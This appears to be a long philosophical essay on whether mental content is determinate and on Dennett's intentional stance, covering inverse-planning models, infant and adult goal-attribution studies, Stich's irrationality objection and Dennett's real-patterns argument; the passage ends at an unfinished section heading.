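# The indeterminacy of mental content and the intentional stance

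## What mental content is, and what it would mean for it to be indeterminate

The content of a mental state is what must be so for the state to be true or accurate. For example, the belief that Paris is in France is true if Paris is in France, and that is its content. Philosophers disagree about how exact such contents are. Each belief may have one content, which someone with enough knowledge could state precisely. Or it may be that any statement of a belief's content is approximate, and people with different purposes would rightly state it differently.

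Suppose a woman arrives at her office without her keycard and tells a colleague, "I left it at home." Does she believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, on some flat surface, or in her coat pocket? *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a similar example. It remarks that a great many propositions could describe the belief, and that it is not obvious that any deeper truth determines which of them the person holds.

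### Content, attitudes and error

Most philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is a sentence that expresses the proposition. The woman believes that her keycard is at home. Her colleague may hope that it is, and her flatmate may doubt it. These are different attitudes to the same proposition.

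A desire also has a content, but when the world doesn't match that content, the desire is unsatisfied rather than false. If the woman believes the card is in her bag when it is on a bus, her belief is false and she has made a mistake. If she only wants the card to be in her bag, she has a reason to be annoyed, but she hasn't made a mistake.

Mental states with content have intentionality, the property of being about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) observe that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term in this sense has nothing to do with acting on purpose. Medieval philosophers took it from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, claiming that all mental phenomena have intentionality and no physical phenomena do.

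Aboutness differs from ordinary relations such as sitting next to someone. Nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, yet people have believed in Poseidon, and a belief in Poseidon is not the same as a belief in Santa Claus. Aboutness also depends on how the object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not, in the most natural sense, hope that the Mad Strangler will. Finally, a belief cannot be about a frog at one moment and a house at the next while remaining the same belief, so if nothing settles what a belief is about, nothing settles which belief it is.

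Perceptual states also have contents, though perhaps not of the kind that a sentence can express. Suppose the woman glances at her desk and a white business card briefly looks to her like the missing keycard. Her experience is inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* starts from judgements like this one. People decide whether an experience is accurate by considering how things are in the world, which suggests that there are conditions under which the experience would be accurate. On a common view, these accuracy conditions are its content.

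The false belief and the mistaken glance are both cases of misrepresentation, in which a state's content is false or inaccurate on that occasion. Misrepresentation requires a standard that the state can fail to meet, and it is not always clear where that standard comes from. Dennett and Haugeland describe a vending machine for US quarters that goes into the same internal state when someone inserts a good enough metal slug. Accepting the slug is a mistake only if the state means "quarter" rather than "quarter or slug", and nothing in the mechanism supports the first reading over the second. The machine can make errors only because its designers and users wanted it to detect quarters. Animals and people had no such designers, so something else must supply the standard. The difficulty already arises with a frog that snaps at pellets as readily as at flies.

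### Indeterminacy and four things that resemble it

An attribution is a statement that a system has a given belief, desire or perceptual state. Content is indeterminate when two or more incompatible attributions fit all the facts equally well and nothing makes one of them right. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, finds likely cases in ordinary self-deception. For example, a man might tell everyone, with apparent sincerity, that his firm is sound while quietly moving his savings out of it. His speech fits the attribution "he believes that the firm is sound", but his banking fits "he believes that the firm is failing". If all the facts about him favour neither attribution, there is no fact about which he believes.

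The phrase "all the facts" distinguishes indeterminacy from underdetermination. Evidence underdetermines an attribution when it does not settle whether the attribution is right but some further fact may. The colleague who hears only "I left it at home" cannot tell whether the woman remembers putting the card on the bedside table, but she may remember it vividly, and he could ask her.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, draws the same line. He imagines someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history, and who must work out from this what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how anyone could discover Karl's beliefs in real life. What Karl believes, desires or means is indeterminate wherever the physical facts do not settle it. It follows that two physically identical Karls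 could not differ in what they believe, and that any two descriptions that are equally correct for one are equally correct for the other. W. V. Quine, whose arguments about translation set off much of the modern debate, also meant indeterminacy in this sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he claimed that there is no determinate meaning to know, not that it is hard to know what people mean.

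Vague words have borderline cases. Suppose the woman believes that she left home early. Half past five is early and ten o'clock is not, but for some times in between it is unclear whether her belief is true. The same problem would arise if nobody believed anything and the word "early" appeared only in a railway timetable. Vagueness therefore differs from the case of the man and his firm, although some philosophers regard it as a kind of indeterminacy. We could give "sound" an exact legal definition and still not know which belief to attribute to him.

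Content can also be unspecific, meaning that it is definite but leaves detail open. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain". It leaves open how many lakes there are, what shape they have and exactly where they lie, but it is clear what would make the sentence false. A map has more trouble leaving such details open, since whoever draws it has to put the lakes somewhere. The encyclopedia calls this kind of openness "indeterminacy", so it is easy to confuse with the indeterminacy this report is about.

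Finally, the correct way to report a mental state can depend on context even when the state stays the same. A security officer wonders whether to cancel the missing card, and the colleague reassures him, "She knows where it is, it's at home." The flatmate, standing in the hall and ready to bring the card over, says just as correctly, "She has no idea where it is." The woman's state is the same in both conversations, but the officer only needs to know that the card is at home, while the flatmate needs to know where in the home it is. The choice of name can matter in a similar way. Cicero and Tully were one man, but someone who believes that Cicero denounced Catiline may not believe that Tully did, so a report that swaps the names may be false.

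### What the keycard does and does not illustrate

This removes much of the puzzle about the keycard. In the simplest version, the woman does not remember putting the card down and is sure only that it is at home. Her belief is unspecific, so it would be wrong to say that she believes the card is on the bed. In another version, she pictures the bedside table but does not mention it, so her colleague's evidence underdetermines what she believes. He could learn more by going home with her and watching where she looks first and whether she is surprised to find the card elsewhere.

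The candidates can all be true together. A card on the bed is also in the bedroom and on a more or less flat surface, and she could believe all three things at once. "On the bed" and "in the bedroom" compete only as answers to the question of what exactly this one belief requires. If the card were on the bedroom floor, the belief would be false on the first answer and true on the second.

Smith and colleagues think some indeterminacy probably remains even so. Their example does not establish this, but a small change to it makes the suggestion more plausible. Suppose the card turns up in the woman's car, in the drive outside her house. It is now hard to say whether her belief was true. Calling the belief unspecific does not help, since even an unspecific belief must be true in some circumstances and false in others, and we would still have to say which these are. The difficulty is partly that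 the word "home" is vague. But it may also be that, before anyone asked, none of her states distinguished between inside the house and outside it.

Dennett's general explanation of how this could happen is that other people constantly press us to put our convictions into words, and the words are more precise than the convictions were. He compares this to a customer who orders baked beans and hears the waiter ask how many. Whatever number the customer gives, he did not want that number before the question. If the woman now says, "I meant in the house", she may be reporting the belief she had that morning, or she may be settling the matter for the first time. The keycard example alone does not show whether there is a fact about what her earlier belief required. There must be one if content is always exact, and denying it requires an argument that nothing about her, including her brain and her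 past, decides the question.

### Why the question matters

One reason is that without some content the woman could not be wrong about anything, and we could not distinguish a false belief from a true belief about something else.

We also use contents to explain what people do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. The explanation would fail if her belief were about milk instead. Experimenters rely on contents in the same way. In one type of placebo study the encyclopedia describes, researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they do not. This separates the effect of the drug from the effect of the belief. According to the encyclopedia,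 Gu and colleagues found in 2015 that the belief had a larger effect than the nicotine on both cravings and a form of learning that depends on the gap between expected and actual reward. The content in this explanation is that the cigarette contains nicotine, but the explanation would work as well if the smokers had believed, more loosely, that they had been given a normal cigarette.

A prediction can also succeed without specifying the content exactly. The colleague can predict from the woman's belief that the card is at home, and her wish to have it, that she will go back for it at lunchtime, but not that she will go straight to the bedroom. So error, explanation and prediction all seem to require content, but it is a further claim that the content must be exact.

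### Three positions

The strongest view is that content is always determinate. A belief may be unspecific, but there is always a fact about what would make it true, whether or not anyone can discover it. Dennett, who rejects this view, describes a version on which a person either has a belief or doesn't, as with a virus, and physiologists could in principle check. A defender of determinacy can also look for the deciding fact in conscious experience. Graham, Horgan and Tienson write that "content determinacy is fixed phenomenally", that is, by what it is like to have the thought (quoted as the epigraph to Pautz's *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*).

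A more modest view is that content is determinate within limits. The facts about a person rule out almost every candidate, but there may be no fact about which of the remaining ones is correct. The woman certainly does not believe that her card is in Panama, but there may be no answer to whether her belief would be true of a card in the car. Lewis can be cited for this view, though with some caution, because what he presupposes is compatible with nothing being left unsettled. He presupposes that the physical facts settle what Karl believes as far as anything settles it, and he allows that there might be two equally correct ways to resolve whatever remains.

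Dennett holds that there is no fact about content beyond the best interpretation. For the woman to believe that her card is at home is for the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour to include that belief. If two interpretations predict it equally well, no further fact makes one of them the correct one. He still thinks belief is an objective matter, because how well an interpretation predicts, and whether another predicts as well, are objective questions. His position can agree with the modest one about how much is settled in any given case, but it makes a distinct claim about what settles it. For Dennett, a fact about the woman's brain or past bears on what she believes only by affecting how well an interpretation predicts what she does.

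## The intentional stance as a method of prediction

If a person's beliefs are whatever the best predictive interpretation of her includes, we need to know how interpreters make predictions. In Dennett's method, the intentional stance, the interpreter treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do. Dennett introduced the method by comparing it with two other ways of predicting a machine's behavior.

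### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose someone is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three stances the player could take. From the physical stance, the player would measure the machine's physical state and use the laws of physics to trace the effects of the electrical input through to the printed move. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. We mostly take the physical stance when something has broken, or in cases like an unplugged computer, where we can predict that it won't reply without knowing any chess.

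From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and relies on what the designers built the machine to do. Someone who has the program can work out the computer's move by following its instructions, provided nothing malfunctions. This can be done at several levels of detail, where the smallest parts might be transistors, units that multiply and divide, or units that generate strategies and test their consequences. We predict most household machines this way. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

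In 1971, Dennett thought that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent can still predict the computer's move by working out which move is best, given the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate. An opponent who does this takes the intentional stance, assuming both that the machine is working properly and that its design is good enough to find the best move.

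The prediction depends on which information and goals the opponent attributes to the computer. Dennett says his prediction might change if he thought the computer had information that he couldn't see four moves ahead. The prediction also depends on the predictor's skill, since a weak player may be unable to work out the best move. But the stance is useful even when it doesn't pick out a single move, because it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to those with some merit, which Dennett estimates at perhaps half a dozen.

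The choice between stances is practical, so an opponent, a programmer and a repairman can take different stances towards the same computer without contradicting each other. Whether the computer really has beliefs is a separate question, and the answer doesn't affect the opponent's calculation.

### From rationality to an act

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes how to predict an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor first works out which beliefs the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then works out which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. The predictor then expects the object to do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

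His earlier paper gives a good example. A mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and some cheese at another on the right, so it ought to believe that they are there. It needs to eat and to stay alive, so it ought to want the cheese and want to avoid the cat. We therefore predict that it will go right, and we don't need any experience of mice in mazes to do so.

To predict what a mouse will do, we need to assume that it will draw conclusions from its beliefs. Suppose we attribute to it the beliefs that there is a cat on the left and that, if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. Unless we also assume that it will conclude that it had better not go left, we can't rule out that it will walk up to the cat. The attributions would then predict nothing, so we have to assume rationality first.

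Dennett uses "ought" in a non-moral sense. His working rule is to attribute to a system belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who has spent an hour in a room will know who else is there, but he probably won't know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, although he could easily have counted. Dennett admits that the rule attributes too much, because people forget, and that it leaves out false beliefs. Attributing a false belief requires a special account of how it arose, and that account consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool also believes, truly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

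The rule for desires is similar. We first attribute basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then desires for whatever the system believes is good for it or is the best means to its other ends. Attributing strange or harmful desires requires a special explanation, as attributing false beliefs does.

This procedure can predict a lot from very little evidence. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman learns by telephone that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will stop outside the house within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The listener doesn't need to know the route, the traffic or the shop. The stance is less good at predicting fine detail. We can't predict the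 exact words of a politician's speech, though we may be confident that he will side with the unions against his party.

A successful prediction of this kind reveals little about how the system works inside. Dennett bets that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He would probably win, but the prediction rests on thirty-five being the right answer and on mathematicians being able and willing to give it, so it doesn't support any theory of how they multiply. It would work equally well for Martian mathematicians. He thinks the stance is no substitute for psychology because it takes for granted the intelligence that psychologists are trying to explain.

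### Lecterns and thermostats

Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in a great many cases. The definition places no conditions on what the system is made of or where it came from, so one may worry that everything counts as an intentional system. Dennett raises this worry himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so taking the stance gave us no new prediction.

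The thermostat is a harder case, because the predictions about it are not empty. Somebody who has never looked inside a thermostat could predict that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. But an engineer can make the same prediction from the design, knowing that a heat sensor opens a switch at a set temperature. The engineer can also predict that a lit match near the sensor will turn the boiler off in a freezing room. We could cover this case by attributing to the thermostat a false belief that the room is warm, but we would only think of doing so if we already knew about the sensor. So the intentional stance adds nothing for someone who knows the thermostat's design. It does add something with the chess computer, because even a person who has the whole program cannot work through it in time to play.

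*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test than convenience, on which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The paper holds that this test would exclude thermostats. An example that Dennett uses against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires, shows how the test works. Suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the training had produced only a sequence of movements, the mouse would take four steps and poke its nose into the air. We expect it to take a fifth step. The attribution "it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring some" covers both the old movements and the new ones. A thermostat has one sensor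 and one switch, so there is much less for an attribution to unify.

An attribution can also capture how things seem to the subject. In another of Dennett's examples, an experimenter rewards a man for pressing the button under the longer of two drawings, then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make lines look longer or shorter than they are. The intentional stance correctly predicts that he will choose the line that looks longer to him. If he had learned to respond to actual length, the illusion would not affect his choice.

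Dennett thinks that a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, though enormously, so he draws no sharp boundary that would exclude it from having beliefs. The thermostat's mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Strictly, then, we should say only that it believes that some A is too F, not that the room is too cold, because nothing in the device determines what A and F are. Suppose we give it the ability to recognize shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without rebuilding. Eventually, there is in practice only one way to interpret its states, as beliefs about heat and this room, though Dennett holds that this is never so in principle.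 The additions therefore make the intentional stance more useful, since the design is now too complicated to work through, and make the content of the device's states more specific.

### Working backwards from the act

The procedure in *True Believers* predicts an act from beliefs and desires. An interpreter often needs to do the reverse and infer the beliefs and desires from an act she has seen. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give a mathematical version of this inference in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, and present it as a way to make Dennett's idea precise.

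They model an agent's planning as a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the result and penalty of each action. In their version every action carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational agent takes the shortest path. Since real agents stray from the shortest path, the model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where an action's value is higher when the agent can reach the goal that way with a smaller total penalty. β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost never making a mistake when β is very high.

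The next step is to reverse the model with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The probability of a goal given the observed actions is proportional to the probability of those actions given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal, which is how probable it was before the agent did anything. To use the rule, we calculate this product for each possible goal and then scale the results so that they add up to one.

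For example, imagine an agent in a corridor with A at the left end and B at the right end. The agent must step left or right each turn, and each step has a reward of −1. If the agent wants A, stepping right adds two steps to its trip, because it has to come back, so the two actions differ in value by 2. With β = 1, the agent is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to step left as right, which gives a step left a probability of 0.88. By the same reasoning, a step left has a probability of 0.12 if the agent wants B.

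Suppose that A and B each have a prior of 0.5, and that the agent takes one step left. The rule gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for A and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. If the agent takes a second step left, the figures before division are 0.5 × 0.88² ≈ 0.387 for A and 0.5 × 0.12² ≈ 0.007 for B, and the probability of A rises to about 0.982. We can predict the third step by averaging over the two goals. The probability that it will also be to the left is 0.982 × 0.88 + 0.018 × 0.12, or about 0.87.

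### The same path with a different belief

The calculation above left out the possibility that the agent wants B but wrongly believes that B is at the left end. It would then plan exactly as if it wanted A, so the probability of a step left is again 0.88.

Suppose the prior is 0.5 for "wants A", 0.45 for "wants B and knows where it is" and 0.05 for "wants B and believes that it is on the left". After the agent takes two steps left, the probabilities are about 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The path has almost ruled out that the agent wants B and knows where it is. But "wants A" is still ten times as probable as the mistaken belief, as it was at the start, and fifty more steps to the left would not change this ratio. Our preference for "wants A" over the mistaken belief therefore comes entirely from the prior.

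Dennett had described this trade-off between belief and desire in 1971. A man's standing under a tree indicates that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It could also be evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. We could ask him whether he believes this, but his answer helps only if he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett escapes this circle by saying that, in general and in the long run, people have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

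Baker and colleagues' calculation depends on a similar but stronger assumption, that the agent can see the whole environment and has beliefs that match it. This amounts to giving the mistaken belief a prior of zero. Their method can find a single most probable goal partly because it doesn't allow the agent to be wrong about where things are. They also sketch a more general model in which beliefs depend on what the agent has been able to perceive, but they did not implement it in this paper.

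The corridor example shows underdetermination, and more evidence would help. We might learn that the agent had seen B on the right before it set off, which would make the mistaken belief much less probable. Or we could wait until the agent reaches the left end. If it finds A there and turns round, it probably wanted B all along.

### How infants and adults interpret movement

Some evidence suggests that people interpret behaviour by assuming it is efficient, and that they start early. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported a habituation study, a method that relies on infants losing interest in what is familiar and looking longer at what they don't expect. The infants watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a block to reach a larger circle until their attention fell off. The experimenters then removed the block and showed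 them two scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in the other it moved straight to the large circle. Infants who were tracking only movements should have looked longer at the straight movement, because it was new. Instead, they looked longer at the old jump, which was now an unnecessary detour. Infants in a control group, who had seen the same jump with the block standing out of the way, showed no such difference.

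Later work makes it less likely that infants simply extrapolate from an agent's past behavior. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that six-month-olds expect an agent to take the most efficient path its surroundings allow, even when the agent has acted inefficiently before. This resembles Dennett's advice to assume first that an agent is rational and revise afterwards.

But it is doubtful whether the infants attribute beliefs and desires at all. We can explain why a chicken crossed the road by citing an outcome ("to get to the other side") or a mental state ("it wanted to be on the other side"). *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later paper from the same line of research, argues that one-year-olds begin with explanations that cite only outcomes, and that mental-state explanations develop out of these. An infant at this stage could not consider that the agent in the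 corridor might be mistaken about where B is. Infants do respond to what other people can see as well as to their goals, but Liu (2021) considers it an open question whether they combine what people want, see and make happen into a coherent theory.

Baker and colleagues tested adults, so they could compare their model with numerical judgements. In their first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap in it. The experimenters told participants that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species and was heading for a goal. The animation paused at certain points, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

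The table shows how well four models correlated with the average ratings. Three use inverse planning with different assumptions about goals. The fourth is a simple rule based only on the alien's last move.

| Assumption about the alien | Judging its present goal | Judging its earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It can have a subgoal on the way to a fixed goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
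| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal model did best in both experiments, but the simple rule was close behind because the last step and the whole route suggested the same goal on most paths. They differed on some of the paths where the wall had a gap. In one example, the alien ignored the gap, walked round the wall and reached a point where its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The changing-goal model gave a similar result, but the simple rule gave A and B about the same probability.

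I would take these results as good evidence that adults assume efficient movement when they attribute goals in a simple maze.

They are much weaker evidence about belief, because participants had no reason to think that an alien was mistaken about the maze. The instructions had also told participants that the aliens were intelligent and had goals. A close match between the model and the ratings shows how people attribute goals, but not that the attributions are right, since the dots in the animations had no goals.

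In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as a mistake, so it matched people's judgments best when β was 0.5, which makes the agent unreliable. The changing-goal model matched them best when β was 2, which makes the agent more reliable. An interpreter can therefore explain the same detour by supposing that the agent plans badly, or that it plans well and changed its goal. She can adjust how rational she takes the agent to be, as well as what she takes it to believe and want.

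### Stich's objection from irrationality

The intentional stance assumes that agents are rational, but people are often irrational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, argues that this is a devastating problem for Dennett. Suppose an astronaut sets his controls incorrectly and sends his craft into a spin. We might say that he slipped when calculating the setting by hand, or that he knew there was an asteroid nearby, and could even see it through the window, but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent, because such an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich adds that psychologists who study mistakes in reasoning would have no coherent subject matter if believers had to be ideally rational.

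Dennett claimed that when a prediction fails, we first look for something that the person didn't know or didn't want, and only later question his rationality. We suppose, for instance, that he didn't hear or doesn't know English. Stich replies with the case of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him the wrong change. Stich first assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that the boy believes quarters are worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat him out of two cents.

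Stich agrees that some failures make us look for hidden beliefs or motives. He imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He later says that he had memorised the instructions, was paying attention and saw the light, but it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this as an excuse. Stich also imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop a dangerous operation. Oscar's data entailed that it was dangerous, but only by way of a theorem that nobody had yet proved, so he has an excellent excuse. Stich explains the difference by saying that we measure other people against ourselves and not against an ideal. We can easily imagine missing what Oscar missed, but not doing what Otto claims to have done.

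Dennett also expects rationality because he thinks natural selection has designed us to believe what we ought to believe. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat every similar food as poisonous. Most of its beliefs about these foods could be false, but it would avoid the few that might kill it.

Dennett has answered the general problem in two ways. *Intentional Systems* gives the stricter answer, which compares belief to chess. Suppose that games among a group of weak players contain three illegal moves on average, and that neither player notices them. We wouldn't conclude that they are playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. They are playing chess and making mistakes. Dennett thinks that we similarly shouldn't relax the standard for belief to allow for human error. When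 someone sincerely contradicts himself, we can't coherently describe him in terms of beliefs, and we have to use the design stance or the physical stance to predict what he will do.

The comparison shows that a standard can apply to people who don't meet it, but it doesn't deal with the boy at the lemonade stand. We can easily describe him in terms of beliefs. He believes he has given the right change, and he is wrong because he made a mistake in subtraction.

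Dennett's milder answer is that the interpreter only starts by assuming perfect rationality. According to *True Believers*, she revises this assumption downward as circumstances require, and she only needs the system to be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter for what it is about to do. In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, another 1981 essay, which Stich quotes, Dennett accepts that we also learn from experience what other people tend to believe and want, and correct our attributions accordingly. But he insists that what we learn this way rests on a framework of norms about what it is rational to believe and do.

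This seems to be enough to save the stance as a method of prediction. The β of Baker and colleagues is a simple example, since their model begins with perfect planning and then allows for error, but only random error. If the boy always forgets to carry the one, his mistakes will follow a pattern that we would have to learn by watching him or other children. More observations would also help us choose between explanations of the wrong change, because a cheat's mistakes will usually be in his own favour, while a boy who is bad at sums should sometimes give too much.

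Stich also doubts the framework of norms itself. He thinks that we often have no clear idea of what someone ought to believe. He asks whether Nixon ought to have believed that he would not be impeached, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect off to the right or only that there is some food there. Under the procedure, we attribute the beliefs that the frog ought to have, but the frog will snap to the right in either case, so more observations may not remove the doubt.

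## Whether beliefs attributed from the intentional stance are real

A method can predict well even if it assumes something that doesn't exist. A navigator can work out where a star will rise by pretending that the stars sit on a huge sphere that turns around the Earth. The intentional stance might be like this. We can predict that a woman will go home at lunchtime by treating her as someone who believes her keycard is there, but a critic may say that the prediction's success shows only that the method works, not that she has the belief.

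Realists about belief hold that people really have beliefs, and that attributions are true or false whether or not anyone finds them useful. Instrumentalists hold that attributions are tools for prediction, and that there is no further question about whether they are true. Fictionalists hold that attributions are strictly false but that we should keep making them because they are useful, just as navigators calculate their position as if the stars lay on a sphere around the Earth.

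Dennett does not fit easily under any of these labels. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics have attacked the comparison from both sides. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) quotes Peter Smith, who thinks centres of gravity are useful simplifications and statements about them are strictly false, and Fred Dretske, who thinks they are real. Dennett then defines his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would hold every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. He is less interested in whether such points exist than in why centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously and his lost sock center doesn't. He argues that beliefs deserve to be taken seriously because they belong to a pattern that is really there.

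### The Martians who know only physics

In *True Believers*, Dennett develops an objection that he credits to Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who understand us as well as a good engineer understands a thermostat. They can predict our every movement from physics alone, so they do not need to attribute beliefs to us. It seems to follow that we are believers only from the point of view of observers who cannot predict us this way.

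Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a generalisation. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have dialled with another finger or used different words, or another broker could have placed the order, and the market would have reacted the same way. The Martians could presumably calculate each of these alternatives separately, but they would not see that in all of them somebody ordered 500 shares.

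He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will follow the telephone call about the boss coming to dinner. They make the same prediction, but the Martian has to calculate, among much else, that the car will brake at a crossing five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the crossing, so the Martian would think her success was magic.

Dennett points out a flaw in this story. A Martian who competes against a human already treats her as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. He concludes that the Martians might fail to see that we have beliefs but couldn't lack the concept of belief, since beings who observe, predict and communicate must at least see themselves as having beliefs.

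Dennett's Martian example makes it plausible that someone could describe the world completely in physical terms and still miss a pattern. But people also see patterns that aren't there, as in horoscopes, so Dennett needs a test for whether a pattern is real.

### A test for patterns

The test in *Real Patterns* uses six pictures, or frames, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed all six. Along each row it alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, making five black squares with gaps between them, a pattern Dennett calls "bar code". It also added noise by printing some dots in the wrong colour. The noise was 1, 10, 25 or 33 per cent in five of the frames and 50 per cent in the sixth, which looks like a random scatter.

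Dennett asks how much information we would need to send someone an exact copy of a frame. We can always send the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for bar code and then the exceptions to it might take fewer. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts a series as random if no exact description of it is shorter than the full listing. If there is a shorter description, the data contain a pattern.

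How much we save depends on how we code the exceptions. The obvious way is to number the dots and list the wrong ones. A number up to 900 takes ten bits, so this works well at 1 per cent noise, where there are about nine exceptions. At 10 per cent there are about ninety, and the list is already as long as the full listing. A better code goes through the dots in order and spends very little on long runs without an exception. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, an ideal code of this kind needs on average

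900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

The last column of the table supposes that the rule itself takes another 40 bits.

| Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Bits including the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 113 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 462 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 770 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 863 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 940 |

By this test, bar code is present at every noise level up to 33 per cent and absent at 50 per cent, although the same program printed that frame too. The result at 33 per cent is close, because there would be no saving if our language needed 100 bits to state the rule. The length of the rule matters less with more data, because listing the exceptions in ten such frames would save ten times as many bits, and we would still state the rule only once.

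Dennett argues that we can't compress the last frame just by naming it "F" and sending that letter, because we need a system that could name any frame, and there are so many possible frames that their names would take up to 900 bits. The same kind of counting shows that most frames have no pattern. If we fix the code before we see the frame, fewer than one in 500,000 possible frames have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the listing.

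A shorter description of the data can exist even if no one has noticed it. If we converted a frame into a string of digits in base sixteen, most of us would see no pattern, but the pattern would still be there. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski 2025) separates this objective part of the view from a part that depends on the observer. How well a given rule shortens the data is a mathematical fact, but there are usually several good rules, and our purposes determine how much detail we are willing to lose and how much calculation we are willing to do.

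Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from patterns of dots to people. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. A cell with two such neighbours stays as it is, a cell with three will be on, and any other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. But the grid also contains larger objects, such as gliders, groups of five cells that travel diagonally, and in principle one could build a chess computer out of them. Someone who recognised the computer could predict its next state by working out White's best move, whereas someone who knew only the rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess prediction could fail, since the program may play badly or a stray glider may wreck the computer.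 Dennett thinks we also accept some risk of error in exchange for ease when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him.

### Two patterns in the same behaviour

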